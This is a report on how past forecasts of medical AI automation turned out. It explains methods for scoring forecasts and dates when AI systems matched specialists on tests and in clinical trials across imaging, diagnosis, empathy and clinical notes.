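# How Past Forecasts of Medical AI Automation Turned Out, and What They Say About Expert Judgement of AI Progress

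## What counts as a forecast of medical automation, and how to score one

Forecasts of medical automation are predictions of when machines will do work that doctors do now. AI researchers, doctors, investors and expert panels have made them since the 1960s, and many of the dates they named have passed, so we can compare their predictions with what happened. This report asks whether these experts expected machines to match doctors too early or too late, and whether any errors matter for other forecasts about AI. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, treats the profession's survival as evidence about what AI will do to other jobs. How strong that evidence is depends on what the forecasters predicted and what would have counted as a correct forecast.

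A radiologist is a doctor who interprets medical images, such as X-rays and CT scans, and reports the findings to the doctor treating the patient. Image reading became the usual test case because the input is a digital picture and the answer is often a short label, which suits neural networks that learn from labelled examples. *What is AI?*, a 2020 review, lists dermatology, radiology and pathology as the main areas of medicine where researchers had applied these networks.

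### Four outcomes behind one sentence

Forecasts about machines and doctors tend to run together four outcomes that can arrive decades apart.

| Outcome | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Test parity | A machine does as well as specialists on a fixed set of cases outside routine care |
| Trial parity | A machine does as well as specialists, or takes over part of their work without harm, in a prospective study with real patients |
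| Autonomous use | Staff in ordinary care act on a machine's result without a doctor checking it |
| Job replacement | Health systems employ fewer specialists because machines do their work |

A prospective study fixes its plan first and then follows patients as they arrive. A retrospective study goes back to stored cases.

The invented forecast "AI will beat dermatologists by 2020" is roughly true if it is read as a forecast of test parity. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Salinas, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2024) pooled reader studies of skin cancer, in which doctors and a machine judge the same images. The algorithms had a sensitivity (the share of cancers caught) of 86.3% and a specificity (the share of harmless lesions correctly cleared) of 78.4%. Expert dermatologists scored 84.2% and 74.4%. Salinas and colleagues call this clinically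 comparable, so "match" fits better than "beat". Their search ran to August 2022, so the review alone can't show whether the 2020 deadline was met, but *What is AI?* already listed several head-to-head comparisons on melanoma.

The same sentence is harder to judge as a forecast of trial parity. Salinas and colleagues class only a few studies as prospective. In one, by Dreiseitl and colleagues, a single expert dermatologist caught 96% of the melanomas and a neural network caught 68%. In another, by Phillips and colleagues, a different system and the clinicians both caught 95%. The forecast would pass if the scorer required only one good prospective result, but not if the scorer required a consistent run of them. Prospective work was also scarce in radiology. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a systematic review of 535 deep-learning papers from 2015 to 2019, found that 98% were retrospective,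 with a median of 460 patients. Almost all the early evidence was therefore about test parity alone.

The sentence is wrong as a forecast of autonomous use, at least in ordinary clinics. In 2024, Salinas and colleagues described European approval of a few dermatology systems as recent and urged researchers to work on AI that assists clinicians. A doctor may still check an approved system's results. The sentence is clearly wrong as a forecast of job replacement, since health systems were not replacing dermatologists with software in 2020. An accuracy study could not have shown job replacement, because that requires employment figures and a reason to attribute the change to software.

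Gans makes a similar distinction within Hinton's remark, arguing that Hinton had the expertise to predict that AI would take over the diagnostic task, but that his advice to stop training radiologists depended on many things outside that expertise. One of these is what else the job involves. Gans cites a figure that diagnosis takes up only about a third of radiologists' time. They also oversee examinations, discuss results with the treating doctors, teach, and adjust scanning protocols. A forecaster who was right about diagnosis could therefore still be badly wrong about the profession.

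Scoring military forecasts raises the same problem. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, assessed predictions from the 1990s about the technology of 2020. They counted a technology as available if someone had built a complete system and qualified it through tests, had put it on sale, or had fielded it, even experimentally. They did not require wide fielding, because armies often wait for a war before they buy, and that delay should not count against a forecast about engineering. Hospitals similarly wait for payment rules, regulators and insurers before they adopt a technology. If a single score covered both capability and use, an error about one could cancel or hide an error about the other.

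The choice of outcome also changes the dates that experts give. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years. A subset of respondents forecast when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply. Their combined forecast reached 50% after 122 years. Both questions concern what machines could do, regardless of adoption, so a strict reader would expect nearly the same answer to each. Anyone who scores such a survey against events has to use the wording the respondents saw.

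### What makes a forecast scoreable

A scoreable forecast has a date, a named or defined forecaster, and a resolution criterion, meaning the observable fact that decides whether the forecast came true. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for lessons in old forecasts with horizons of ten years or more and found most collections hard to learn from, largely because the forecasts lacked such features. A 1972 forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be scored by measurement alone. A 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 has dates but no resolution criterion, because the forecasters never stated how accurate a reliable forecast must be.

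Even a precise forecast can be hard to score, because the data needed to check it may be missing or inconsistent. Muehlhauser cites a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. The checkers found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted from age 15. Forecasts about doctors' jobs have a similar problem. The numbers of licensed radiologists, filled posts and hours worked can change differently, so the scorer has to choose one measure before looking at the figures.

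Good criteria for scoring a forecast specify the task, the comparison group and the standard. One milestone in the survey by Grace and colleagues was a machine that folds laundry as well and as fast as the median employee of a clothing shop. A medical equivalent would specify the kind of image, the disease, the doctors in the comparison and the measure of accuracy.

Scorers also need to define who counts as an expert, and a well-known mistake shows why. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and reported that those of experts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that finding to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction was argued from "expert authority", not whether the forecaster was an expert. It therefore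 excluded an AI researcher who argued from a model and included a journalist who relied on experts. Rodney Brooks and Ray Kurzweil, among others, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. The boundary is no clearer in medicine, where a radiologist knows the work, a machine-learning researcher knows the method, and an investor may know neither. A comparison between such forecasters means little until the scorer has written down which group each belongs to.

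### Vague words, "never" and forecasts not yet due

A forecast that machines will "soon" read scans can't be scored for timing because it gives no date. A scorer who decides in hindsight that "soon" meant five years is scoring their own interpretation. Dan Luu, who checked the predictions of well-known futurists, gave John Naisbitt no accuracy figure because the predictions were too vague to score. If a forecaster gives a range, such as five to ten years, the forecast can be scored at both ends, with the difference between the two scores reported as part of the result.

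"Better than a doctor" needs a more precise definition. Mazurowski (2021), in *Do We Expect More from Radiology AI than from Radiologists?*, asks which radiologist "radiologist level" refers to, on what metric, and against what ground truth. Researchers usually compare a machine with the average or median of a group of readers, a standard that about half of radiologists would fail. A machine may therefore outperform many practising doctors years before it matches the best. The choice of metric can also change whether the machine or the doctor comes out ahead. In the pooled figures of Salinas and colleagues, algorithms caught 92.5% of skin cancers and generalist doctors 64.6%, but the algorithms correctly cleared 66.5% of harmless lesions, against 72.8% for the doctors.

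Muehlhauser notes that even a loose forecast is sometimes easy to judge, because every reasonable reading of it comes out true or every one comes out false. A scorer can therefore test the most lenient and the strictest reasonable readings, record a verdict if they agree, and otherwise mark the forecast as ambiguous and leave it out of the totals. Scorers can also give partial credit. Kott and Perconti let their assessors grade statements as half true or mostly true, and the result then depended on the measure used. The same 81 statements averaged 0.76 on the graded scale, while 81% were graded at least half true and 89% pointed to a promising line of research.

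Scorers can also distort a forecast by rewording it to make it easier to score. Kott and Perconti turned statements of the form "X may be possible by 2020 if research goes well" into "X will be available by 2020", which makes cautious forecasters seem more confident than they were. Armstrong and Sotala set a better standard, which is to extract the most reasonable checkable version of a claim without strengthening claims one dislikes or weakening those one favours. Scorers should keep any condition the forecaster attached, and if that condition was never met, they should count the forecast as neither right nor wrong.

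Armstrong and Sotala count predictions that something will never happen as valid forecasts because they rule out some futures. They cite the Boeing engineer who said that nobody would ever build a bigger plane than the 247, which held ten people. Such a prediction can be refuted but never confirmed, so the claim that machines will never match a radiologist at some task is either already false or still undecided. Once refuted, it counts as forecasting too late. A negative prediction with a date is easier to score. For example, Kott and Perconti list a 1990s statement that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms by 2020, which a scorer could mark right or wrong that year.

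Counting "never" as a forecast also corrects an imbalance, because a collection that includes only predictions that something will happen can contain many premature forecasts but omit the people who thought it impossible. Kott and Perconti concede that they did not measure false negatives, the technologies that arrived although nobody in their sample had predicted them.

An open forecast is one whose date has not come and whose event has not happened. Open forecasts should be counted separately, and there can be many of them. By March 2022 the foundation Open Philanthropy had made 2,850 forecasts about its own grants and related events, of which 1,345 were ready for scoring and staff had scored 743. If someone predicted in 2015 that an event would happen in 2040, an earlier arrival would show that the forecast was too late, but nobody can show that it was too early until 2040 has passed.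 Scorers who count the early arrivals and leave out the open cases without comment will therefore make long-range forecasts as a group look too late. The remedy is to report the number of open forecasts alongside the resolved ones.

### The Brier score

For forecasts that come with a probability, the standard tool is the Brier score, after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. For one yes-or-no event it is

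Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened by the date and 0 if it did not. A scorer averages the result over all the forecasts. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, summed the squared gaps for every possible outcome, rain and no rain alike, so the original scale runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the modern figure for a yes-or-no event.

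Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to write down anything other than their real opinion. The squaring achieves this. Suppose a doctor believes that an event has probability b but reports p. The score the doctor should expect is

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = (p − b)² + b(1 − b)

The last term does not depend on the reported probability p, and the other is smallest when p equals b, so forecasters who overstate or understate their belief score worse on average.

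A score also needs a baseline for comparison, because easy questions produce good scores. In Brier's example, ten forecasts of rain scored 0.19 on the original scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster with no skill who said 30% every time would have scored a worse 0.42. Rain has a known frequency that can serve as the baseline, but there is no such frequency for the first machine to match radiologists at a task. Muehlhauser lists the missing baseline among the main obstacles to learning from old long-range forecasts.

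Most of those forecasts also lack a stated probability. Treating a flat "machines will do this by 1990" as a 100% forecast would repeat the mistake of stripping out caveats, so the Brier score is suitable only for forecasts with a stated probability. A scorer can still mark the others true or false and measure how far off their dates were.

### The wait ratio

That measure is the wait ratio: the years an event took to arrive, divided by the years the forecaster allowed.

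W = (year of event − year of statement) / (year named − year of statement)

A value above 1 means the forecast was too early, and a value below 1 means it was too late. Dividing by the forecast length makes a five-year error count for more in a five-year forecast than in a fifty-year one. However, small errors in very short forecasts can produce extreme ratios. If someone expected an event in one year and it took three, the ratio is 3, although the forecast missed by only two years.

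Averaging the ratios of actual to forecast wait can be misleading. Suppose two people each forecast ten years, and one event takes five years and the other twenty. The ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their mean of 1.25 suggests a tendency to forecast too early, even though the two forecasts were wrong by the same factor in opposite directions. Taking base-2 logarithms corrects this, because the ratios become −1 and +1, which average to 0. Each unit represents a doubling or halving of the forecast wait.

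Suppose a forecaster says in 2010 that an event has a 70% chance of happening by 2020, and it happens in 2025. It had not happened by the deadline, so o is 0 and the Brier score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, well above the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. The wait ratio is 15/10 = 1.5, with a base-2 logarithm of about 0.58. If the event had happened in 2021 or 2060, the Brier score would have been the same, but the wait ratio would have been 1.1 or 5. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance by 2020 must also reach 50% at some earlier year, and using that year in place of 2020 would make the ratio higher than 1.5. The 50% year is the fairer one to use when forecasters supply it.

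The form of the question can shift that year. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the years in which the chance of an event would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and others for the chance within 10, 25 and 50 years. The two forms are logically equivalent, but in the survey's regression, respondents who named years expected a wait about 29% shorter before machines surpassed humans at every task. That difference alone is enough to turn a wait ratio of 1 into 1.4.

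Some forecast events have still not happened. If the invented event had not happened by December 2026, 16 years would have passed against a forecast of ten, so we would know only that W > 1.6. The forecast would be premature, but by an unknown amount. Dropping such cases would remove some of the worst premature forecasts from the record, and treating 1.6 as final would understate their error. A median handles these cases better than a mean, because a case's eventual value doesn't affect the median if its lower bound is already above it. When the forecast date has not yet arrived, even the direction of the error can be unknown. In 2026, a prediction made in 2020 for 2040 has a ratio known only to exceed 0.3, so the event could still come early, on time or late.

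How large an error is too large is a matter of convention. According to Kott and Perconti, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) counted a forecast as successful if the event fell within 30% of the forecast length on either side of the named year, which corresponds to a wait ratio between 0.7 and 1.3. The invented forecast fails that test, as did most real ones. About 38–39% succeeded at horizons up to ten years, and 14% beyond that. The paper also found that technology forecasts were as likely to overestimate the wait as to underestimate it, and that expert judgement was better at predicting whether an event would occur than when. Muehlhauser commissioned a follow-up from the same research team and found its results hard to learn from, so the figures are a rough guide. A reasonable starting expectation is still that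 wait ratios for forecasts about medical machines should fall on both sides of 1, unless something about medicine or AI pushes them one way.

### Why one forecast cannot show calibration

Calibration measures how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. The hypothetical 70% forecast failed, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 70% forecasts fail 30% of the time. One miss can't show whether the forecaster was overconfident or unlucky.

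A series of forecasts can show the difference. Brier grouped 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability. When forecasters gave rain a chance of 80% or more, it rained half the time, and when they gave it 40–59%, it rained 29% of the time. They could tell wetter periods from drier ones, but their probabilities were too high. Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, works through an example of 64 forecasts with a smaller gap between probabilities and outcomes. Of 12 events given a 75% chance, nine happened, which matches the forecast, but two of the eight events declared impossible also happened.

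A survey provides one test of calibration for each separate event it asks about, however many people respond. If three hundred doctors each give a 70% chance to the same event happening by the same year, they will all be right or all be wrong together. A survey about many different milestones is a better test. Grace and colleagues asked about 32, though these are not fully independent because one advance in machine learning can bring several of them forward at once.

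## When machines matched specialists in tests and clinical trials

Forecasts that machines would match doctors can't all be scored against a single date, because machines reached specialists' level at different tasks in different years, and at some tasks they still haven't. The date also depends on the source. Microsoft released results from its diagnostic system MAI-DxO in June 2025, but *Science* published the peer-reviewed version only in October 2026. Since most of the forecasts concern what machines can do, the fairer date is the first public report of a credible comparison. Even that can come a year or more after the researchers collected their data.

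### Diabetic eye disease

Clinics screen people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, by photographing the back of the eye. Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Retinal Fundus Photographs*, trained a neural network at Google on about 128,000 photographs graded by ophthalmologists. They tested it on two further sets, taking the majority verdict of at least seven ophthalmologists as the correct answer. In the larger set, of 9,963 photographs, the network caught 90.3% of the cases that needed referral and cleared 98.1% of the others. The individual ophthalmologists did about as well. The main figures exclude photographs too poor to grade, and the network checked for little besides this disease, but November 2016 is a credible date for when a machine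 matched specialists in tests of this one task.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reported the first strong trial, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care clinics. Clinic staff with no background in eye photography took the pictures, and the system, IDx-DR, gave a result without an eye doctor's help. The trial checked these results against a specialist reading centre's assessments of more detailed images. IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, above the preset minimums of 85% and 82.5%. The US approval of April 2018 was based on this trial.

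The IDx-DR trial didn't compare the system with doctors, so it showed only that the system was good enough to take over part of their work. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) directly compared Google's system with retina specialists, using photographs of 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases and the specialists detected 84.8%, with specificity of about 95% for both. AI therefore matched specialists in a trial by 2022, or by 2018 if the IDx-DR trial counts.

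### Mammography

*Stand-Alone Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Detection in Mammography* (Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues, 2019) pooled nine reader studies with 2,652 examinations and 101 radiologists. It compared the software with the radiologists by AUC, the probability that a reader gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The software scored 0.840, and the radiologists averaged 0.814. The software outscored 61% of the radiologists, but not the best ones.

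Freeman, Geppert and colleagues (2021), in *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes*, reviewed the studies that came closest to real screening. Of the 36 systems in the larger studies, 34 were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than two radiologists who settled disagreements together. The 2019 date is therefore right if the best systems are compared with an average reader of mammograms, but a stricter standard would give a later date.

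In most European programmes two radiologists read every mammogram, so the second reader is an obvious role to give software first. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in which two radiologists and a commercial system read the mammograms of 55,581 women at one Stockholm hospital. One radiologist plus the software found 261 cancers, two radiologists found 250, and the software alone found 246. The software alone was still non-inferior to two radiologists, meaning that it was not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. Radiologists still discussed the suspicious cases before recalling anyone.

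The number of interval cancers, which are found between two screening rounds and include those that readers missed, is better evidence of a method's safety than the number of cancers it detects, because some of the extra cancers detected may be harmless. The Swedish MASAI trial was large enough to count interval cancers. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to a procedure in which software first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, with the software's marks on suspicious areas. In interim results published in August 2023, the procedure with software required 44% fewer readings.

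Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, which met the standard for non-inferiority but did not prove a reduction. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. MASAI is strong evidence for replacing most second readings, but it did not test screening without radiologists, because a radiologist read every mammogram in both groups.

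The German PRAIM study tested the same idea in ordinary practice. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) compared 260,739 women whose radiologists had used AI software with about 202,000 whose radiologists had not. With the software, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so differences between the two groups of women could explain part of the gap despite statistical adjustment. PRAIM supports the Swedish trials, but the date of trial parity comes from those trials. They showed parity for part of the reading in 2023 and had resolved the main doubt about safety by January 2026.

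### Chest X-rays, skin lesions and pathology slides

For three other kinds of image, the first claims of parity came in 2017, but the trials have been fewer or less favourable.

The best-known of these claims concerned CheXNet, a Stanford neural network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) asked four radiologists to label 420 X-rays and scored each reader against the labels of the others. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of pneumonia cases a reader catches with the share of the reader's pneumonia diagnoses that are correct. CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. Both scores are low because the radiologists often disagreed about what counted as pneumonia.

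In *Exploring the ChestXray14 dataset* (2017), the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner objected to the training data. Software had extracted the labels from written reports, and he found that many didn't match the images. Many X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung also showed the drain already inserted to treat it, so a network could score well by finding the drain. In addition, doctors diagnose pneumonia from fever, cough and blood tests as well as the image. The Stanford group's 2018 follow-up was more convincing. It tested the network against nine radiologists on 14 findings, and the network did as well or better on 11. In *Tuberculosis detection from chest x-rays for triaging in a high tuberculosis-burden setting* (2021), Qin, Ahmed and colleagues compared five commercial products with radiologists on the X-rays of almost 24,000 people in Dhaka, using a laboratory test as the correct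 answer. All five products did better than the radiologists.

The 2017 date based on CheXNet is therefore disputed, but 2018 is a reasonable date for machines matching specialists on a list of separate findings. None of these studies used a machine's readings to make decisions about patients as they arrived, so they can't show when machines matched specialists in clinical trials.

Newer general-purpose models, which accept both images and text, can score well by exploiting patterns in the questions, even if they can't read X-rays. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) compared a range of systems with board-certified radiologists on 200 balanced cases and a harder set of 80. It also sorted the systems by whether their answers depended on the X-ray, and found that some systems' answers did not.

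Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017), in *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, trained a network on 129,450 images of skin lesions and compared it with 21 dermatologists on biopsy-proven cases. The network matched the dermatologists at telling common skin cancers from harmless growths and melanomas from moles. Pooled figures from Salinas and colleagues later supported the claim that AI performs as well as dermatologists in tests. The only favourable prospective study among their examples is by Phillips and colleagues, from 2019.

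A later trial shows why the 2019 date is disputed. Menzies, Sinz and colleagues tested two algorithms on patients at specialist clinics in Australia and Austria (*Comparison of humans versus mobile phone-powered artificial intelligence for the diagnosis and management of pigmented skin cancer in secondary care*, 2023). One diagnosed suspicious lesions as accurately as the specialists. The other, which had beaten doctors in earlier experiments, was about 12 percentage points less accurate than the specialists. A forecaster who relied on those experiments would have given too early a date for AI matching specialists in clinical trials.

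In pathology, *Diagnostic Assessment of Deep Learning Algorithms for Detection of Lymph Node Metastases in Women With Breast Cancer* (Ehteshami Bejnordi, Veta and colleagues, 2017) reported a competition between algorithms to find breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. The best algorithm had an AUC of 0.994 on 129 slides, while eleven pathologists who worked through the same slides in about two hours averaged 0.810. A pathologist with no time limit scored 0.966, so most of the gap came from the time limit. As of December 2017, then, algorithms had matched pathologists on a test of one narrow task. *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases in sentinel lymph nodes* (van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues, 2024) reported a later trial of software for this task in a Dutch hospital. Pathologists who had the software's help ordered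 fewer extra stains. They still read every slide, so the saving was in laboratory work and the trial did not test whether the software could match them.

### Reading a whole scan

A system that detects pneumonia checks an X-ray for one condition, but a radiologist has to report whatever is there. Forecasts about "reading scans" usually refer to this broader task, which machines began doing much later.

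In one part of the UK's fellowship examination for radiologists, candidates have 35 minutes to report 30 X-rays from any part of the body and need 27 correct answers to pass. Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, gave ten mock versions to 26 newly qualified radiologists and to Smarturgences, a commercial product already in use at more than ten European institutions. The product covered seven findings and could not interpret some body parts, such as the spine and abdomen. It scored 79.5% and passed two of the ten examinations when the researchers left those images out, but scored 68.7% when they marked those images as wrong, as an examiner would for a human candidate. The average radiologist scored 84.8% and passed four.

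The product also made different errors from radiologists. It was right on ten of the 20 X-rays that most radiologists got wrong, but it got 14 of the 148 that nearly all of them got right wrong. The researchers call the study prospective because they recruited the readers in advance, but the images came from a stored collection. The study therefore compared the product with radiologists on a test rather than in clinical practice, and the product did not match them.

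Nearly four years later, a system from Alibaba's research arm, DAMO Academy, and a hospital of Zhejiang University passed a broader test on the abdomen. *Science* published the work on 18 September 2026. *RADAR* reports that the developers trained the model on more than 400,000 abdominal CT scans and radiologists' reports on them. Earlier systems needed experts to mark the disease on each training image by hand, which limited them to one or a few diseases. This model first separates the scan into organs, then learns which passages of the report describe each organ. It covers 146 findings in 18 anatomical structures.

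According to the Chinese outlet 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), the model's average performance on scans from 300 patients was higher than that of 23 of 26 radiologists from 14 institutions. The three who did slightly better were all senior, but the model outperformed the other eight senior radiologists. Across nearly 40,000 examinations from clinical practice, its average AUC was 0.913.

This is the first credible date for test parity in reading a whole type of scan. Neither the model nor the doctors had the patient's history or blood tests, which radiologists use in practice, and the result covers only abdominal scans with contrast dye. The study's registry entry, *Rapid Abdominal Diagnosis With AI & Radiology* (2025), lists it as observational and retrospective, so it can't count towards trial parity. The nearest prospective evidence from CT covers only the liver. *Large-scale AI-guided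 liver malignancy diagnosis* (2026) reports a trial in which doctors working with AI found 51 previously missed lesions, 15 of them malignant. The trial had no comparison group and tested AI only as an aid to doctors.

General-purpose chatbots are further behind at radiology, though they have improved quickly. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 deliberately difficult X-ray, CT and MRI images and asked for a single diagnosis from each. In September 2025, board-certified radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, the same group's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reported that Google's new model scored 51% through its web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through its programming interface.

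Gemini's lead over the trainees is less certain than the title suggests. The original paper's breakdown by type of image gives the trainees 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, which average about 56% when weighted by the number of cases. Their reported total of 45% is lower than all three scores, so the total and the breakdown cannot both be right. If the breakdown is right, Gemini only matched the trainees. Either way, it scored far below the radiologists.

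The second version of the test, released by July 2026, has 200 cases. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* gives results for 16 models and a panel of radiologists. Each had to state a confidence level with every answer and could answer "I don't know", which scored zero. Confident correct answers earned the most points, and confident mistakes lost as many. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists. A forecast that machines would name the right diagnosis as often as radiologists had therefore nearly come true by mid-2026, even on hard cases, but a forecast that they would report low confidence when they might be wrong had not.

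Two other tests from 2026 point to the same weakness in reading images. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) gave models difficult cases over several rounds of questions. They scored 0.949 on average in neurology but 0.646 in radiology, the lowest of the specialties. In October, *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven leading systems on 32 real cases, each chosen for a feature that misleads anyone who relies on familiar patterns. The systems tended to stop searching after finding one abnormality and to follow a misleading patient history even when the image contradicted it. The correct answers were based on what later happened to each patient. *ClinEdge* included no scores for doctors, so it is better evidence of how models fail than of whether they match doctors.

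### Diagnosis from written cases and in conversation

Language models do better when they are given the findings as text. In September 2026, a model from the company OpenEvidence scored 100% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination, as Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*. The questions supply all the relevant facts and a list of possible answers, so they test knowledge more than diagnosis.

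The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes detailed accounts of puzzling patients, which make for a harder test. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, first posted in November 2023, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues gave 302 of these cases to a Google model and to 20 doctors. For each case, they listed up to ten possible diagnoses. The model's list included the correct one in 59.1% of cases, compared with 33.6% for doctors working without help.

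Microsoft's MAI-DxO started with only a short description of the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests, each with an estimated price, before giving a diagnosis. Several copies of a language model played different doctors who proposed diagnoses, challenged them and checked the cost. The 2025 version solved up to 85.5% of 304 journal cases, while 21 doctors who were not allowed to look anything up averaged 20%.

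The *Science* version of October 2026 partly answers the objection that the comparison was unfair to doctors. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that MAI-DxO scored 83%, generalists without references 22%, and doctors who could use textbooks and internet searches 36%. The system's lead therefore shrinks from 61 points to 47 when doctors can look things up. On a separate set of cases resembling ordinary emergency work, it scored 80% and doctors 47%, a lead of 33 points. 박 also reports TechCrunch's objection that in a real hospital specialists or teams would handle cases as difficult as those in the main test. The patients were simulated, and as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes, the work did not establish any effect on patients. Microsoft has arranged a study at Beth Israel Deaconess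 Medical Center in Boston to compare the system's advice with that of doctors there.

Test parity with generalists on written cases therefore dates from November 2023. Parity with the right specialist, or with a team, is still open.

Doctors usually have to get the facts from a patient before they can make a diagnosis. AMIE, a Google system, does this by text chat. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, first posted in January 2024, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues had actors play patients in consultations with AMIE and with 20 primary care doctors, without telling the actors which was which. In the 2025 journal version, specialist assessors rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, including diagnostic accuracy. The format favoured AMIE, because text chat suits a language model and most doctors are not used to seeing patients that way.

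In March 2026, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI in an ambulatory primary care clinic* reported results with real patients. Before an appointment at Beth Israel Deaconess, 100 people chatted with AMIE while a doctor monitored the chat and could stop it. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases. Assessors who did not know the source judged its lists and treatment plans to be about as good as those of the clinic's own doctors, though the doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective. This is the best candidate for trial parity in diagnosis by conversation, but it is provisional because the study was small, had no control group, and compared AMIE with primary care doctors rather than specialists.

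### Empathy, clinical notes and surgery

Many doctors expected empathy to be the last part of medicine that machines would reach. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions Posted to a Public Social Media Forum*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT 195 questions that doctors had answered on Reddit. Health professionals who did not know who had written each reply rated 45.1% of the chatbot's replies as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'. The doctors were unpaid volunteers whose replies averaged 52 words, while the chatbot's averaged 211. The patients did not rate the replies.

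Later work has repeated the result. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 comparisons, and chatbots scored higher in 13. Nearly all the evidence comes from written replies rated by people who were not the patients. It is therefore fair to say that a forecast about how empathetic a machine's written answers seem came true in April 2023, but not a forecast about comforting a frightened patient in person.

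In *Adapted large language models can outperform medical experts in clinical text summarization*, first posted in September 2023, Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues had ten doctors compare summaries by models and by medical experts. The doctors judged the best model's summary equal to the expert's in 45% of cases and better in 36%. In *Physician- and Large Language Model–Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, Williams, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) found that a model's summaries of 100 hospital stays were as good overall as doctors' summaries but contained more errors (2.9 per summary against 1.8).

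The trials tested software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two products or to their usual routine. One product cut the time spent on notes by about 10% compared with the usual routine, and the other made no clear difference. Doctors had to correct the drafts and sometimes found serious mistakes in them. On a lenient reading, the software had taken over a small part of the work by 2025.

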